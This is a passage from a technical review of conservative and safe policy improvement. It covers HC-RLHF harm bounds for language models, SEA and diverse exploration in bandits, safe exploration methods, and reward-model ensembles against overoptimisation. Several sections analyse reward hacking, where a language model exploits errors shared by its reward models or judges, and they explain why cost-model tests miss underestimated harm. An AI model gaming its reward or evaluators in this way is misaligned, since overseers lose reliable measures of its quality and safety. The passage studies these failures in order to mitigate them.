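Here B is the number of answers in a training batch, m is the number of prompts held back for the test, and t_B and t_m are the corresponding Student's t quantiles. A plain t bound on the test data would have K = t_m/√m. K is larger here to allow for the many models considered during training, some of which look safe by luck. Chittepu and colleagues found that the multipliers 4 and 2 balanced safety and helpfulness well, but these values have no theoretical derivation.

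After training, the candidate answers the held-back prompts and the cost model scores the answers. The algorithm returns the candidate only if the upper confidence bound on its average cost, computed with a t-test, is within the limit. If the limit τ is not zero, the proof requires subtracting τ from each score, but the printed algorithm omits this step. The t-test makes the guarantee approximate, although an appendix gives a version for bounded costs that uses Hoeffding's inequality.

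The search uses a much larger margin than the test. With δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, the test adds only 0.02 standard deviations to the average cost. If B is 128 (32 answers on each of the four processors used), K is about 0.50, so the search requires an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit, about 25 times the test's margin. Most of the search margin comes from the batch term, which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. In practice, the search imposes a stricter cost limit, with an extra penalty on models whose answers vary a lot in harmfulness.

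#### Results against Safe RLHF

The experiments used three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. Chittepu and colleagues first trained them on the Alpaca dataset to follow instructions. Both methods used the same reward and cost models, which were trained on an existing dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness.

To measure the violation rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 resampled prompts each time. The limit on average cost was zero, and the permitted error probability was 10%. All 30 models stayed within the limit on a large separate dataset. Zero violations in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, so the result only just supports the 10% guarantee. They report no comparable set of repeated runs for Safe RLHF, so any reduction in violations is unmeasured. Every candidate passed the safety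 test, so the test did not prevent any violations in these runs.

One experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five cost limits on LLaMA3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and one run per limit. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. With so much data, sampling error is probably not the main reason Safe RLHF failed at those two limits. Training can also end before the penalty for excess cost has lowered the average cost to the limit, and a larger safety margin helps with that too.

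For a judgement that didn't rely on the trained reward and cost models, Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to compare answers to 100 new prompts:

| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

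Chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the advantage in helpfulness, but the evidence for an advantage in harmlessness is weaker. If the two LLaMA models were equally harmless, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the Qwen models is 10%. The comparisons don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the models again.

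Surprisingly, the more cautious method was also more helpful. The trained reward model gave the same result, scoring HC-RLHF's answer higher in 70% of cases where both LLaMA models gave safe answers, and in 92% of such cases for Qwen2.5-3B. A stricter limit can't raise the highest achievable value of the same objective, so the gain in reward probably comes from differences in how well the two training runs worked, not from the bound. A fairer test of the bound would give Safe RLHF the same training procedure and a cost limit half a standard deviation lower.

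### What the guarantee covers when a model scores the harm

The guarantee for HC-RLHF applies to the average score from the cost model and doesn't limit the share of harmful answers. If 95% of answers score −10 and the other 5% score +20, the average is −8.5, well below zero, even though one answer in twenty is very harmful on the same scale.

The zero point is also a problem. Both methods train the cost model to predict which of two answers people will call more harmful. The predicted probability that they choose answer y over answer y′ is

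1/(1 + e^−(c(y) − c(y′))),

where c is the cost. Adding 5 to every cost leaves all the differences, and so all the predictions, unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't establish which score separates harmless answers from harmful ones. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so a cost limit of zero has no fixed meaning in their experiments. Someone would have to compare the scores with direct judgements of harm to choose a meaningful τ.

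*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF's cost model for a related reason. When both answers in a comparison are harmless, the model still has to assign a higher cost to one. In the paper's examples, Safe RLHF's cost model rates harmless answers at 0.80 and 0.70 and classes them as unsafe, while the paper's own cost model rates them at 0.05 and 0.35. The criticism also applies to HC-RLHF, because its cost model learns from the same kind of comparison. Overestimating harm, as in these examples, makes a language model too cautious, but underestimating it would let an unsafe model pass.

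The held-out test can't detect such underestimates, because the cost model that guided training also scores the test answers. Using separate prompts protects against a lucky choice of prompts, but not against errors in the scorer, which a later section covers for reward models. The statistical method doesn't require a learned scorer, though. People could label the test answers as harmful or harmless, and the algorithm could compute an upper bound on the harmful share. If the limit is 2% and the true share is 1%, about 1,000 labelled answers would give a 90% chance of passing at δ = 0.1. That is a modest amount of labelling for a single final test, and the guarantee would then cover harm as those people judge it.

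After a result of "No Solution Found", the base model is a safe fallback only if it has passed a test of its own. The result counts as safe in the proof, and Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a practitioner may then return to the base model. But the LLaMA model before either kind of safety training lost 85% of the harmlessness comparisons with HC-RLHF and won 7%.

The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts after deployment. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common and that people may rephrase them to avoid detection. Users who look for weaknesses will shift the prompts toward those that produce more harmful responses.

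## Repeated deployment, where caution also limits what is learned

Most of the methods described so far choose a policy from a complete log. An organisation that chooses policies repeatedly learns mainly about the actions it takes, so each choice affects what the next log contains. If its rule for choosing policies avoids poorly measured actions, the organisation may never measure them better.

### How the lower-bound objective gets stuck

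Suppose a website can show its visitors action A, which has 600 successes in 1,000 trials, or action B, which has 14 successes in 20. The true success rates are 60% and 70%. Each round brings 1,000 new visitors, and the website shows all of them the action with the higher 95% lower bound. The table assumes that observed rates stay at their true values. Its last two columns show what happens if the website also shows B to 20 visitors in every round, whatever the bounds are:

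| Start of round | A's bound | B's bound | A's bound, with exploration | B's bound, with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.531 | 0.575 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.582 | 0.531 | 0.582 | 0.581 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 0.531 | 0.585 | 0.603 |
| 10 | 0.592 | 0.531 | | |

Without exploration, A's bound rises each time the website chooses A, while B's can't change. The website loses 100 successes per round for as long as it follows the rule. With 20 trials of B per round, it switches to B in round 3. If B's true rate were 50%, those trials would reduce successes by only two per round.

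The mean objective can get stuck too, if B does badly in its first 20 trials. An optimistic rule, which picks the action with the highest upper bound, almost always gives B a chance. Here are the probabilities for the first round, with A's record fixed and ties going to B:

| Rule | Doesn't try B when B is worth 0.70 | Tries B when B is worth 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest lower bound | 58% | 0.2% |
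| Highest estimate | 11% | 6% |
| Highest upper bound | 0.5% | 40% |

Unlike with a fixed log, trying B now provides information for later rounds. But the optimistic rule sends a full round of 1,000 visitors to B to get that information, which loses 200 successes if B's success rate is 0.40.

*Conservative exploration* limits the reward lost to exploration. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes conservative methods as those that keep performance within some margin of a baseline's. Typically, such a method tries an uncertain action only if the total reward would stay within that margin even if the action's reward were at its lower bound.

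Suppose the website's operator knows that A is worth 0.60 and accepts a 5% loss, so the site must earn at least 0.57 per visitor. The operator can then show B, with its lower bound of 0.531, to 43% of visitors in the first round, which is enough to establish that B is better. An untried action with a lower bound of zero could go to only 5% of visitors. A small tolerance therefore allows much more exploration when the uncertain action already has a fairly high lower bound.

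### SEA: deploying a policy only when the bounds separate

Jagerman and colleagues wanted to improve search rankings without any such loss. Their *Safe Exploration Algorithm*, SEA, keeps one policy in use while it trains another. The learned policy starts as a copy of the baseline, which is also the first deployed policy. In each round, SEA does the following:

1. Take the deployed policy's action, and record the situation, the action, its probability and the reward.
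2. Adjust the learned policy to make rewarded actions more likely, with each reward divided by the probability of its action.
3. Use the whole log to compute a lower bound on the learned policy's value and an upper bound on the deployed policy's value.
4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, deploy the learned policy.

After deployment, the new policy generates the log, so the log contains actions the baseline would seldom have taken. The required performance also rises, because each candidate has to beat the policy it would replace. But in the Daedalus experiments, the required performance stayed at the initial policy's level.

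The bounds use importance sampling and the same empirical Bernstein inequality as the capped bound of Thomas and colleagues, but without the cap. The range of a weighted reward is therefore the largest reward divided by the smallest action probability. If that probability is 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the range term alone widens each bound by 0.86 after 1,000 rounds and by 0.086 after 10,000. After 10,000 rounds, a candidate would need an estimated lead of at least 0.17, before counting the term for the spread of the data.

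Requiring the two intervals not to overlap is also stricter than testing the difference. Suppose both estimates have normal errors with a standard error of 0.02. Separate 95% bounds then require a lead of 0.066. A direct 95% test of the difference requires only 0.047 if the errors are independent, and 0.033 if their correlation is 0.5, which is plausible for estimates from the same log.

The safety argument is short. If both bounds hold at the moment of deployment, then

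V(learned) ≥ lower bound ≥ upper bound ≥ V(deployed).

Each bound fails with probability at most δ, so the chance of deploying a worse policy is at most 2δ. Jagerman and colleagues used δ = 0.05, which makes this limit 10%.

As with Daedalus, that limit applies to one round. Over ten possible deployments the limits add up to 100%, and the experiments ran for millions of rounds. The printed algorithm also trains the policy on the same log it uses for the test. The inequality requires a policy chosen independently of the test data, which is why Thomas and colleagues hold data back. The formal guarantee is therefore weaker than it appears from the proof, although Jagerman and colleagues observed no bad deployment in any of their repetitions.

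#### What SEA gained and what it gave up

Jagerman and colleagues simulated two kinds of task, classification and document ranking. The classification datasets were handwritten digits (USPS, 10 classes), newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups, 20 classes) and news stories (RCV1, 53 classes). The policy picks a label, and the only feedback is whether that label earned a reward. The ranking experiments used three public search datasets, MSLR-WEB10K, Yahoo Webscope and Istella-s, each with between 10,000 and 36,251 queries. Simulated users click on documents in the top ten and are more likely to look at those near the top.

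They deliberately made the baselines mediocre by training them on 1% of the classification data or 0.1% of the ranking data. They also varied the noise. In the noisiest classification setting, a correct label earned a reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%. In the noisiest ranking setting, users who looked at a document clicked on it with a probability ranging from 40% if it was irrelevant to 60% if it was a perfect match.

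The comparison included methods that deploy every update immediately, and BSEA, a version of SEA that compares the two policies' estimated means and ignores the bounds. The table gives total gains over the baseline after a million rounds. For classification, this is the reward, and for ranking, it is a standard quality score between 0 and 1 for each list (nDCG@10):

| Task | Immediate deployment | SEA | BSEA |
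|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, exact rewards | 564,285 | 540,070 | 564,201 |
| RCV1, noisy rewards | 5,222 | 21,777 | 25,313 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, exact clicks | 115,823 | 71,508 | 95,561 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, noisy clicks | 66,465 | 0 | 0 |
| Istella-s, noisy clicks | −17,795 | 0 | 0 |

(The immediate method is Boltzmann exploration in the first row, ε-greedy in the second and an online ranking method, RankSVM, in the others.)

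Methods deployed immediately were usually safe on the classification tasks, because they also started from the baseline's weights. The exception was ε-greedy on RCV1 with noisy rewards. It was 1,362 below the baseline after 100,000 rounds but later recovered. On Istella-s with noisy clicks, the online ranking method kept falling further behind the baseline and was 138,289 below it after ten million rounds. Nearly 90% of the documents in that dataset are irrelevant, so random clicks mislead a learner badly.

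SEA avoided this loss by never deploying a new policy. It also never deployed one on the other two ranking datasets with noisy clicks, where doing so would have helped a lot. After ten million rounds on MSLR-WEB10K, the online method had gained 849,714 and SEA about 1.

A method that only learns from the baseline's log, and never deploys what it learns, earns the same reward as the baseline during training. Its final policy can be worse than SEA's. On MSLR-WEB10K with exact clicks, the final ranking score was 0.35 for this method and 0.43 for SEA. On 20 Newsgroups with noisy rewards, its accuracy was 0.53, against SEA's 0.70. On USPS and RCV1, Jagerman and colleagues found no noticeable difference.

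BSEA's results matter most for the choice between means and bounds. BSEA was as safe as SEA in every condition and often improved faster. After 10,000 rounds on 20 Newsgroups with exact rewards, it had gained 1,936, compared with 1,083 for SEA. In the ranking tasks with noisy clicks, it also deployed nothing useful or harmful, so the bounds can't explain why SEA avoided the loss on Istella-s. Evaluating the policy on logged data before deployment was enough to avoid that loss.

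These conditions favoured the mean objective, because the logs were large and each candidate was a gradual improvement on the last rather than one chosen as the best of many. In Mountain Car, too, Jiang and Li got the best results without a penalty when the candidates were good and the datasets weren't tiny.

### Deploying several policies that pass the test

SEA still deploys a single policy at a time. In *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) point out that this biases the next safety test towards similar policies, because importance sampling estimates their performance most precisely. The search then tends to stay near the current policy, even if much better policies exist elsewhere.

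Their remedy, *diverse exploration*, deploys every candidate that passes. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Divide the new trajectories equally among the deployed policies, and put a fifth of each policy's trajectories in the training set and the rest in the test set.
2. Train one candidate on the full training set and the others on random resamples of it.
3. Compute a lower bound for each candidate with a t-test, and correct for the number of candidates.
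4. Deploy all the candidates that pass. If none does, keep the current set.

The required level comes from the deployed policies' own results, so it tends to rise as they improve.

Suppose policies P and Q have both passed earlier tests. Candidate 1 resembles P, and candidate 2 resembles Q. Each trajectory gives an estimate with a variance of 1 for the candidate that resembles the policy that generated it and 9 for the other. With 100 trajectories from P, the standard errors are 0.10 for candidate 1 and 0.30 for candidate 2. With 50 from each policy, both standard errors are 0.22.

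Cohen and colleagues prove that an equal division gives the best worst-case guarantee of evenness when the next candidates are unknown. The average variance is the same as if one deployed policy, picked at random, had generated all the data. But evenness does not always help. The equal division raises candidate 2's chance of passing a 95% test from 51% to 72% if that candidate is truly 0.5 above the required level, but lowers candidate 1's chance from 99% to 56% if that candidate is 0.4 above it. The method helps most when the large improvements are far from the current policy.

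Cohen and colleagues compared diverse exploration with an otherwise identical method that trains and deploys one candidate at a time. Their main test was a 4 × 4 gridworld with an extra diagonal move, so that many policies of similar quality take different routes. In 50 runs with 40 trajectories per iteration, diverse exploration confirmed an optimal policy after 16 iterations on average, compared with 22 for the single-policy method. The single-policy method failed in five runs and diverse exploration in none. Diverse exploration also had a higher final normalised return, at 0.73 compared with 0.65.

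The total return over all iterations rose by 12% in the gridworld, but by only 5% in Mountain Car and 3% in Acrobot, where a two-jointed arm has to swing upwards. There was little room for diversity in these two control tasks because each candidate was a mixture that followed an earlier policy 90% of the time, compared with 30% in the gridworld.

Cohen and colleagues report that the share of policies wrongly declared safe was "well below" the permitted 5% in all the experiments. They correct for multiple candidates with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is more lenient than dividing δ by the number of candidates. It limits the expected share of unsafe policies among those that pass, not the chance that any unsafe policy passes. If ten policies pass in every iteration, a 5% limit allows an average of one unsafe policy every two iterations.

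### Limiting the size of each update

Mixing a candidate with the current policy also limits how much harm one update can do. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration (2002) moves only a small fraction of the way towards a new policy, and has a lower bound on the resulting performance that depends on that fraction. Trust-region policy optimisation (Schulman and colleagues, 2015) extends the idea to general policies. The new policy's value is at least a predicted value minus a penalty, which is 4γε/(1 − γ)² times the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in any state. Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the most that any action's value differs from the old policy's average in the same state. The prediction assumes that the agent visits states as often as under the old policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the multiplier is 39,600. A predicted gain of 0.1 would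 then guarantee improvement only if the divergence were below about 0.0000025, so learning would be extremely slow. In practice, trust-region methods drop the penalty and limit the average divergence to a chosen value such as 0.01, which keeps updates moderate but gives up the guarantee of improvement. The bound also doesn't cover sampling error in the estimate of the predicted gain.

### Pessimism about safety, optimism about reward

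When harm is measured separately from reward, an algorithm can be cautious about harm and still seek out actions with uncertain rewards, as long as it stays within the harm limit. Caution can still restrict learning, because a pessimistic estimate of harm may initially exclude the best policy. The algorithm therefore also has to collect data that lowers this estimate.

#### Falling back partway through a run

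Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume that a conservative policy is already available, for example from a simulator or old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, can switch to this *prior policy* at any step of a run. Before each action, it adds up

(cost so far) + (pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes this action and then follows the prior policy).

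If the total is below the cost budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the prior policy. The pessimistic estimate comes from a learned model of the environment, with a penalty added for every step on which the model's predictions are uncertain.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4. The model predicts a further cost of 5, and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The total is 11, so the prior policy takes over. If more data reduces the penalty to 0.5, the total is 9.5 and the agent may continue. Reducing uncertainty therefore allows more actions under the same budget.

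SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside the learned model. A simulated run ends wherever the prior policy would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would still earn. This encourages the agent to find ways to avoid the takeover when they would earn more reward. The optimism comes from a bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Unlike SEA's guarantee, this one covers the whole learning process. They also prove that the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The assumptions are strong:

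- The environment changes smoothly, with normally distributed noise and a known limit on its complexity.
- The model's uncertainty intervals contain the true dynamics.
- The prior policy meets the cost limit in every environment that the initial knowledge allows, and from any state its expected cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy.

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in five simulated tasks with slightly wrong dynamics, then had SOOPER continue learning with the correct dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five tasks. Whenever a competing method also met the limit, SOOPER performed about as well or better. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout.

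Five repetitions without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 45% per repetition, so these results don't show that the rate is below a small δ. The practical version also measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. If the networks all make the same mistake, the penalty for uncertainty is too small.

#### Requiring safety in many sampled environments

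Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the uncertainty charge with a set of possible environments. Their algorithm draws M versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a distribution over functions. As data accumulate, it trims each version to fit the current uncertainty intervals. In every episode it looks for the policy with the highest reward in the average model, subject to two conditions:

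- The expected cost is below a slightly tightened limit in all M sampled environments.
- The total uncertainty along the policy's expected path is above a chosen threshold.

The algorithm therefore maximizes mean reward and applies pessimism only in the cost constraint. The second condition forces the agent to learn something, but has no effect if the most rewarding policy is already informative enough. SOOPER's bonus, in contrast, always influences the choice of policy. When no safe policy meets the second condition, exploration ends and the algorithm returns the most rewarding safe policy.

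The guarantee requires at least one sampled environment to be close to the true one. Vignola and colleagues assume normally distributed noise, a known limit on how far the dynamics can differ from the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe in every environment within that limit. Under these assumptions, they prove that all the policies meet the cost limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With further assumptions, the final policy is also close to the best one the algorithm can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

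The guarantee can require an enormous number of samples. Suppose the state has two variables and each sample has a 1 in 22,000 chance of being close enough. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 66,000 samples. With four variables of the same kind, the chance is squared, and the requirement rises to about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

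They compared a mean constraint with a pessimistic one in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The version that applied the cost limit only to the average model violated it in both tasks. The version that applied the limit to all the samples met it in every episode, and its reward was still close to the best possible. Each result comes from five runs.

They repeated the comparison on a race car, using an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. The version that used only the average cost estimate had more costly collisions during training, while the version that used the whole ensemble stayed within the limit and improved on its initial policy. They ran each version only three times. Still, these results differ from those of BSEA, where comparing means caused no measured harm, probably because optimising up to an estimated limit tends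 to overshoot it, as in Sun's budget example.

#### When nobody observes the baseline's outcome

*Bayesian optimisation* searches for the best setting, such as the temperature of a chemical reaction, when each test is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. The safe version tests only settings that the model predicts are safe by a suitable margin. Among these, it chooses one whose result is uncertain and that might be the best or show that more settings are safe.

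Safety may mean doing no worse than a baseline treatment, but a patient who receives the new treatment doesn't also receive the old one. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, therefore estimate an upper bound U on the outcome that the baseline would have produced. A test counts as safe if

(observed outcome) − U + ω ≥ 0,

where ω is the deterioration that the user will tolerate.

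They compute U by *conformal prediction*. The analyst trains a model to predict outcomes under the baseline, then measures how far outcomes exceed its predictions in separate calibration cases. With 99 calibration cases and a permitted error rate of 1%, U is the new prediction plus the largest of the 99 errors. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 1% chance of being the largest.

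The algorithm widens its safety margin when it detects too many violations and narrows it when it detects few. Because U is sometimes too low, the algorithm aims for a lower rate of detected violations than the user permits. For a permitted rate α and an error probability ε for U, Avery and colleagues set the target at (α − ε)/(1 − ε). With α = 5% and ε = 1%, the target is about 4.04%. The formula assumes that the two kinds of error are independent. Without that assumption, the target would be 4%. With four uncertain baselines, each with an error probability of 1%, the target falls to about 1%.

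Unlike guarantees for expected reward or cost, this one concerns individual outcomes, and it permits some violations. It assumes that the calibration data match the new cases, if necessary after reweighting for differences such as patients' ages. The 1% error rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, about one set in twenty gives an error rate above 3%, and that rate applies to every later test in the same run.

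Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator and on film recommendations. In the film task, the goal was to recommend less popular films without lowering users' ratings too far below those for a popular choice. The method's true violation rate stayed below the permitted rate in both tasks, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation without a safety constraint far exceeded it. A version that knew the baseline's outcomes came closer to the permitted rate, so some of the method's caution came from not observing them. Raising the tolerance ω made the algorithm fall back to the baseline less often and find better solutions. The comparison with unconstrained optimisation doesn't show how much of the safety came from using an upper bound instead of a simple prediction of the baseline's outcome.

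## Averaging or taking the minimum of several reward models

HC-RLHF, the method for harm limits described earlier, tests a language model with a learned scorer. Using more test prompts doesn't correct the scorer's errors. One partial remedy is to train several reward models on the same human preferences and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. Averaging their scores is a version of the mean objective. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, is meant to work like a lower bound.

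### How strong optimisation lowers quality

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, they have the language model generate N answers to a prompt and keep the one the reward model scores highest. They can also use the reward model's scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, as in HC-RLHF, often with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model.

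Under either method, the predicted reward can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation* or reward hacking. Suppose a language model answers a maths question correctly 20% of the time, and one answer in 1,000 is a wrong answer that the reward model scores above all others. Otherwise, the reward model always prefers correct answers. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer with probability 0.999ᴺ − 0.799ᴺ, which is 20% with one answer, 96% with 16, 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. The probability rises at first because a larger sample is more likely to include a correct answer, then falls because the sample is also more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model scores highest.

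*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a way to measure overoptimization without human judges. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people, labelling the data used to train smaller reward models and later scoring the optimised answers. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given divergence.

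### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If k reward models give an answer the scores R₁ to R_k, with mean R̄, the rules are:

- the mean, R̄ = (1/k)·Σ Rᵢ;
- the minimum, min Rᵢ;
- the mean minus a variance penalty, R̄ − λ·(1/k)·Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)².

The rules can rank two answers differently:

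| | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Answer 2 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Answer 1 has the higher mean because of a single high score, which may be an error. Answer 2 has the higher minimum, and it also ranks higher under the variance penalty if λ is above about 0.2.

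With λ = 0.5, answer 1 gets a score of 0, lower than any of the five models gave it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain this by deriving all three rules from one formula:

−β · ln[(1/k) · Σ e^(−Rᵢ/β)].

The result approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Answer 1's scores are far from normal, so the two methods give different results. With β = 1, the formula gives it 1.22, while the corresponding variance penalty gives it 0.

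Hahami and colleagues also point out that a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test which rule works best.

The variance penalty also depends on the units of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty. So a given λ doesn't correspond to a confidence level, but a multiple of the standard error does if the errors are roughly normal.

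### What the ensembles gained

Coste and colleagues had a language model with 1.4 billion parameters write two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. In some experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to match roughly how often human annotators disagree. They then trained ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Best-of-N used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and PPO ran for 3,000 steps.

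With best-of-N and reward models of 44 million parameters, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all raised the final gold score above that of a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Only the mean led to overoptimisation, which occurred with noisy labels.

With PPO, taking the minimum or applying the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

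The win rates help to separate the benefit of using several models from the benefit of caution. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against policies optimised with a single reward model, with 25% label noise and λ = 0.5:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-N, mean | Best-of-N, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
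| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-N, averaging alone gave most of the advantage. With the 44-million-parameter models, the mean, the minimum and the penalty each won about 58% of comparisons. Being conservative helped more with PPO, where the penalty added 7 or 8 percentage points to the win rate.

With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores rose about 2.5 times during training when PPO maximised their mean, compared with 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that training on the mean moved the language model towards answers that some reward models overrated.

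Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. They report average gold scores and win rates, but not how often a trained model ended up worse than the original, so we can't get a violation rate from their results.

### Errors that every model shares

Taking the minimum prevents an overestimate only if at least one model doesn't make it. In the maths example, if only a tenth of each model's errors are common to all five models, taking the minimum raises the share of correct answers at N = 1,000 from 37% to 90%. At N = 10,000 the share falls back to 37%, because the search has reached the errors common to all five.

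In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much ensembles help when the preferences come from people instead of a gold model. They pretrained five versions of a language model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time, on both summaries of Reddit posts and assistant dialogue.

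Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On the Reddit summaries, best-of-N with the largest reward models beat the original language model's answers in 90% of comparisons when it used an ensemble with different pretraining, 87.3% when the members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when it used a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, and it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

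Taking the mean was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine scores, and taking the minimum was worse overall. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on the Reddit task.

The minimum also has a technical problem because a reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed zero point, just like the cost model in HC-RLHF. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 higher than the others', the minimum will almost never use that model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a minimum or median is meaningless without some correction for this, and they added a training term that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

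Several errors survived even in the ensembles with different pretraining, because all the members rewarded them:

- After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became about twice as long, and copied more of the original text.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

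Some of these errors began as weak patterns in the preference data. For instance, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated this preference. An ensemble can estimate uncertainty reasonably well near its training examples, but far from them its members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their scores then agree closely, so a variance penalty is small and the minimum score is too high.

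### More models and more varied models

Later work has mostly confirmed both findings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly an average improves with the number of reward models drawn from one distribution, such as those from different training runs. Adding such models averages out errors that vary between runs but leaves errors common to all runs.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same limit for judges with correlated errors. If each judge's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation 0.5, the error variance is 0.6 for the average of five judges and still 0.505 for the average of 100.

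Using models from different developers may make their errors less correlated. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on the average judgement of four evaluators: the model itself and one each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, but the model still learned to exploit errors the evaluators shared. The experiment tested the mean, so it doesn't show whether the minimum would have done better.

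Other researchers apply pessimism to something other than a few trained reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies a minimum to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against every reward function that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. If the assumed correlation is right, this can cover errors that none of the trained models reveals.

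*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a language model more conservatively on fixed data increased reward hacking when the model later continued training online.

### A pessimistic sampling rule

An analyst can also be pessimistic with only one reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) does this by limiting how far the choice of answer moves from the original language model. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on that model's typical answers. Best-of-N makes an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the original model, so the mean squared error on the chosen answer is at most Nε². The predicted reward is therefore too high by at most √N·ε on average, a bound that grows with N.

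For other policies, the role of N falls to a coverage ratio K(π), the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the answers y that π gives, where π_ref is the original model. If π always gives an answer that π_ref gives 1% of the time, K(π) is 100. The predicted value V̂(π) differs from the true value V(π) by at most √K(π)·ε, which leads to a lower bound:

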